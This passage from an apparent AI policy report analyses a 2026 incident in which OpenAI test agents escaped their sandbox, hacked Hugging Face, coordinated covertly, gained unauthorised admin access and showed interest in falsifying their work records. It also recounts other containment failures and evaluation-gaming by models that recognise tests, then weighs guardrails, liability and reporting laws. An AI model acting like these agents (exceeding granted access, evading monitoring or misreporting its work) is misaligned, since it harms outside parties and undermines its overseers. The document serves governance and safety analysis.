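The known damage was limited. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic have had other containment failures, in which an agent under test or in internal use reaches systems its developer meant to keep it away from. Booth reports that OpenAI had shut down another internal deployment after it got out of its sandbox. Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos had gained unauthorised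 access during internal use, which the company discovered when a researcher at lunch received an email from the model. Outsiders know only about the cases that companies detect and choose to disclose, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

### Whether the agents went rogue

News reports, including Cameron's (2026) *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, quickly described the agents as rogue. The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that this was wrong, because the system had pursued the task it was given and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own.

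They spoke the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, and later investigations support part of each view. The attack grew out of attempts to pass the test, as Woodward argued. But it is hard to say the agents were doing what they were told, because the instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

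Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help other agents cheat. An agent concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a carry-over from training its models to cooperate on shared tasks in other settings. If so, the agents malfunctioned, rather than rebelled, by applying a trained habit in the wrong setting.

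*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. It argues that such language directs attention to the model and away from the managers who designed the test, which could hamper inquiries opened by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several states. OpenAI's follow-up tests support the point about design. The model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and now attributes it to models using "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks. Even if that diagnosis is correct, it does not excuse the company,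 which chose the tasks, the safeguards and the monitoring.

### Whether OpenAI lost control

Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of loss of control. It did not meet Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires regaining control to be impossible or extremely costly. The agents operated outside anyone's control for more than a week, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company began stopping them on the day of its alert. Recovery still disrupted OpenAI's work, because the company locked away the main model involved and delayed several training runs. Its largest planned run remained on hold in late August.

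The narrow definition excludes every case that might serve as a warning, because nobody can be sure that control is beyond recovery until attempts to regain it have failed. The three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out are more useful for early warning: AI systems need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity.

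The agents planned and carried out a complex intrusion by themselves, and by 19 July some had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They showed much less ability to persist when they met resistance. Activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs.

The evidence on whether agents tend to weaken oversight is mixed. Agents knowingly broke the rules, and at least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues examined showed interest in falsifying the record of their own work. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring system, not people. A false record would also mislead a human supervisor, so an agent can weaken oversight without aiming to.

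The environment gave the agents plenty of opportunity, with impossible tasks, reduced safeguards, large computing budgets and no monitoring of their reasoning. They also obtained open internet access and permissions at Hugging Face, neither of which OpenAI had given them. A developer who judges the risk by an agent's initial access will underestimate it if the agent can get more.

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, for much the same reasons they doubted fully autonomous cyberattacks. By July that was out of date, at least for hacking with a very large computing budget. The agents worked together for days and re-established contact after OpenAI's repairs cut it off. They often got in each other's way and misjudged how the test worked, but no single agent had to keep going the whole time. When the agent that created the message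 board was running out of its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could have achieved as much alone. A time horizon measures one agent on one task, so it would not have shown what the group could do.

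## Proposed governance responses

Toner and colleagues group the possible responses to these risks into better measurement, technical guardrails and legal guardrails. An accident more ordinary than the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows what each could achieve. Suppose a company stores appointment records for several hundred clinics, and one of its engineers asks a coding agent to delete old test data. The agent has a password that opens both the test database and the live one the clinics use. It confuses the two and deletes the clinics' records.

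### What tests miss

If the developer had asked the model before release whether an agent should delete a production database without permission, the model would almost certainly have said no. The accident would still have happened, because the agent did not realise which database it was in. Its mistake did damage only because the password gave too much access and the scaffolding ran the command immediately, and a test of the model alone covers neither of these.

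Toner and colleagues therefore recommend integration testing, which runs the whole agent with its tools in a realistic environment. Here, that environment would be a copy of the company's systems, including the shared password. They warn that without such environments, people will discover what agents can do mainly from what the agents do in the real world. But realistic tests are expensive, and an agent that passes at one company may fail at another where the databases have confusing names.

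Tests also lose value when a model can tell that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 was becoming more common. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p in real use, recognises a test with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. The tests will then show

observed rate = p × (1 − r)

If the true rate p is 5% and r is 80%, the observed rate is 1%. Running more of the same tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may have made the model more careful with problems that look like tests.

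Toner and colleagues propose collecting data on agents already in use as well as testing them, much as environmental agencies monitor pollution as well as regulate factories. They suggest tracking how many people and businesses use agents, what they use them for, and how much web traffic agents generate. This data would make trends in accidents easier to interpret. If twice as many companies lose databases because of agents in a year, agents could have become less reliable, or four times as many companies could be using them.

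### Guardrails in the database example

Training can make a model less likely to delete the wrong database, but Toner and colleagues say such measures have so far only reduced bad behaviour and cannot rule out a particular action. They focus mainly on the software around the model and the outside systems it uses.

Access control would have been the surest protection. If the agent's password had allowed it only to read the production database, the deletion would have failed regardless of the model's reasoning. Read-only access makes an agent less useful, however, because some legitimate jobs, such as reorganising live records, require permission to change them. Companies often let an agent use its owner's login, which is convenient but lets the agent do everything the owner can. Toner and colleagues suggest that agents could improve security because they could easily handle secure login methods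 that people find too cumbersome.

Interruption is less helpful against deletions because they can finish before anyone stops the agent. An automated monitor could react in time by blocking any command that would delete many records. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage, such as leaving half the records in an old format and half in a new one, so the agent may need a safe way to back out.

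Making the agent's actions reversible would limit the damage. The company could restore the records from a backup, as long as the agent's password did not also give access to the backup, but it would lose any appointments made since the last copy. Toner and colleagues also suggest building agents that can recognise an irreversible action and ask for authorisation first. This safeguard would not have prevented this accident if the agent believed it was deleting test data. Backups also conflict with privacy because they keep personal information the company might otherwise have erased.

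Activity logs would show which command the agent ran, whose login it used and whether anyone approved it, though they would not have prevented the loss of the records. Without logs, the company could not reliably prevent a repeat or establish who was at fault. But the logs might also contain patients' names and appointments, which thieves could steal and the police might be able to obtain. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that companies, particularly smaller ones, keep too few logs because compliance is burdensome. It wants NIST, the US standards agency, to sort log data by sensitivity and define who may see each type and for how long. A log of the agent's commands that left out the contents of the records would be enough to explain the deletion, so better log design could reduce the conflict with privacy.

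### Whether people check what they approve

Requiring human approval would have given an engineer a chance to stop the deletion. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives deleting a database as an example of a step where even a largely autonomous agent should wait for approval. But the engineer would still have to notice the mistake, and a request to "delete 40,000 old records" looks the same for either database unless it names the database and shows some of the records.

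Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, and IMDA considers it a bigger concern as agents become more capable. This is the judgement of a regulator working with companies, not a measurement of how often reviewers miss dangerous requests. In May 2026, IMDA added advice to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Both measures need careful interpretation. An engineer who approves 500 requests in a row may be inattentive, or the agent may have been right every time. Approving each one in two seconds is stronger evidence of inattention, because nobody can check a database command that fast. A company could measure attention more directly by occasionally inserting a harmless request that the reviewer should reject.

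Requiring human approval less often probably helps. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and an engineer takes 30 seconds to check each one, approvals take an hour and 40 minutes, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. If the engineer checks only the five requests that involve irreversible actions, approvals take two and a half minutes. IMDA recommends this kind of selective checkpoint. This approach depends on someone having correctly identified the dangerous actions in advance, which is easy for deleting a database but much harder for a series of small changes that do damage only in combination.

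### Who pays for the lost records

The clinics could sue the company, and the company could sue the business that sold it the agent. Toner and colleagues outline how US law might handle such claims. Existing law applies to agents, but courts have not settled many of the details.

Under the law of negligence, the clinics would have to show that the company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss as a result. The case would depend on the company's choices, such as the shared password and the missing approval step. Juries often compare a defendant's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so once most companies give agents separate passwords, a company that does not will look careless. Voluntary standards can gain legal force indirectly in this way.

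Product liability applies to commercial sellers whose products were defective when sold. If the seller had designed the agent to run deletion commands without asking, the company using the agent could argue that the design was defective, and a court would judge that claim much as it judges negligence. The claim would be weaker if the company had turned off a confirmation step. Courts have generally not held software companies liable to users under product liability, although Toner and colleagues see signs that this is changing.

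Both kinds of claim are also difficult because the clinics have mostly lost money, and this part of the law is far better suited to claims for physical injury than for purely economic loss. The clinics' contracts with the company may therefore matter more than either doctrine. A patient who was injured after missing an appointment for urgent treatment would have a stronger basis for suing.

The clinics could instead rely on the law of principals and agents, under which an employer (the principal) can be liable for harm an employee causes while doing their job, even if it supervised the employee properly. If courts treated the coding agent like an employee, the clinics would not need to prove that the company had been careless. But they would still have to show that the agent had done something legally wrong, which often depends on what the wrongdoer knew, intended or should have foreseen.

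A court might decide that software has no state of mind and so cannot meet any of these tests. Under some readings of the law, the agent would then have committed no wrong for which the company could be liable. If the company had also taken reasonable care, the clinics would bear the loss, although the company might have been liable if a human employee had made the same mistake. Careless companies would remain liable for their own negligence. This gap in liability matters most when a well-supervised agent does something nobody could have predicted, which may become more common as agents take on longer tasks.

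Courts could close the gap by attributing a state of mind to the agent, as they already do for corporations. They could also ask what a competent engineer would have done with the same information, which requires no theory of machine minds. Some workshop participants stressed that even making an AI agent a legal person would not mean treating it as human, since lawmakers can tailor legal personhood to a purpose.

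Legal scholars, including those who wrote the CSET report, disagree about whether AI agents should be compared to human agents. Supporters argue that an AI agent acts for its user much as an employee acts for an employer, and that courts could draw on well-established rules. Under those rules, the company that benefits from the agent's work would also pay for its mistakes. But it is hard to decide who the principal is, because the user gives the instructions while the app's developer and the model's developer also shape what the agent does, and they may all want different things. An employee can also lose a job or be sued personally, and software faces neither risk. The comparison works fairly well for the clinics, because the company chose the task and granted the access. It works much less well if an outsider hijacked the agent or if a fault in the model made it ignore clear instructions.

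Congress could settle part of this by statute. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The clinics might then have a claim against the model's developer without proving the agent's state of mind. As of early December 2026, the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Toner and colleagues note that liability does not always hold back innovation, since credit card providers developed more secure cards after they became liable for fraud.

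### Guidance, standards and the EU AI Act

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, so governments have also tried to influence how companies set up their agents. Singapore launched its framework at Davos in January 2026 and published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the country's digital ministry, sets out four dimensions:

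- assessing risks in advance and limiting the agent's autonomy and access;
- making people meaningfully accountable, with approval at important checkpoints;
- applying technical controls, including testing before release and, in the fuller framework, monitoring afterwards;
- giving users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

A company that followed this advice would probably have caught the database problem at the first step. But the framework is voluntary, so the careless companies that most need it are unlikely to follow it.

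The US initiative focuses on shared technical standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) lists three pillars: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The identity work is the most relevant to the deletion, because a database that could identify a request as coming from an agent, and on whose behalf, could refuse a deletion that it would accept from the engineer. This work is at an early stage, and NIST's concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the resulting standards to influence government purchasing and supervision, which would put some pressure on companies to follow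 them even without a new law.

The EU AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers software with "varying levels of autonomy", and the rules that apply to an agent depend largely on how it is used. A coding agent that maintains appointment records would not normally count as high-risk, but one that controlled safety equipment in a power grid could. If it did, its provider would have to design it so that people could oversee and stop it. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

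### When a developer must report an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act defines the term the same way. The amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it did not apply to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July 2026.

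Two of the definition's four parts require death or bodily injury, either from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or from loss of control. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July attack was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the definition describes, but the known damage was far below that scale.

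The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no injury or damage results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the July incident against each condition. They thought deception was arguable and the exception for tests probably irrelevant, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

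Both judgements came before Wijk and colleagues reported, later in August, on the agents' interest in falsifying records. This finding strengthens the case for deception only a little, since the apparent target was the scoring system, and it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. The larger problem, as Arnold and Llerena argue, is that a developer has to answer such questions before it must report, even though reports are meant to help the government answer them. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to give only its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

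The Office of Emergency Services replied to critics that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, but a rule that excludes an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company leaves the government dependent on what the developer chooses to disclose. OpenAI itself has since called for a stronger law. In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

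### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a tenth of the property damage in California's definition. Companies that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass the bill this year, but it has not become law.

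A kill switch would probably have made little difference in July. OpenAI could already shut down its agents, but it did not know in time what they were doing. Tom's Hardware also describes the government's power as applying to deployed models, which might exclude an internal test. The bill would be more useful if a company knew its system was causing serious harm but was reluctant to lose the revenue from it.

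### Acting before the evidence is in

These proposals all involve what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. CNAS describes a similar danger for businesses, which may be too cautious to adopt agents or may push ahead until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends gathering evidence before writing prescriptive rules. It favours sandboxes and testbeds, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and sets out 12 main research questions. The database example supports some of that caution. A law requiring human approval for every change to a production database could have produced thousands of approval requests that nobody read and discouraged companies from investing in better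 access controls.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Arnold works, wants mandatory reporting now. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed containment failures within weeks of one another, LawAI (2026) quoted Arnold saying voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events even when nobody was hurt, and would give agencies the power to investigate.

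The two positions are closer than they seem, because a duty to report is a way of gathering evidence. It does not dictate how anyone builds an agent, and lawmakers can narrow it later if the reports prove useless. Supervised trials cannot replace it, because companies choose what to bring to a regulator's sandbox, whereas a duty to report also covers failures they did not expect. The risk of requiring reports too early therefore seems small compared with the risk of waiting. The case for waiting is stronger for rules that prescribe particular technical designs.

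Mandatory reporting gives companies a reason to do fewer risk assessments, since they must report whatever the assessments uncover. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose minimum requirements for assessments and would let companies submit some reports in anonymised, aggregated form. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed FRONTIER Act, raises a harder problem: reports of escapes could fall because developers had trained models not to try to escape, or because the models had learned to try only when nobody was watching. An agency would have some chance of telling which had happened if it had access to the developer's logs and tests, but not if it received only a date and a short description.
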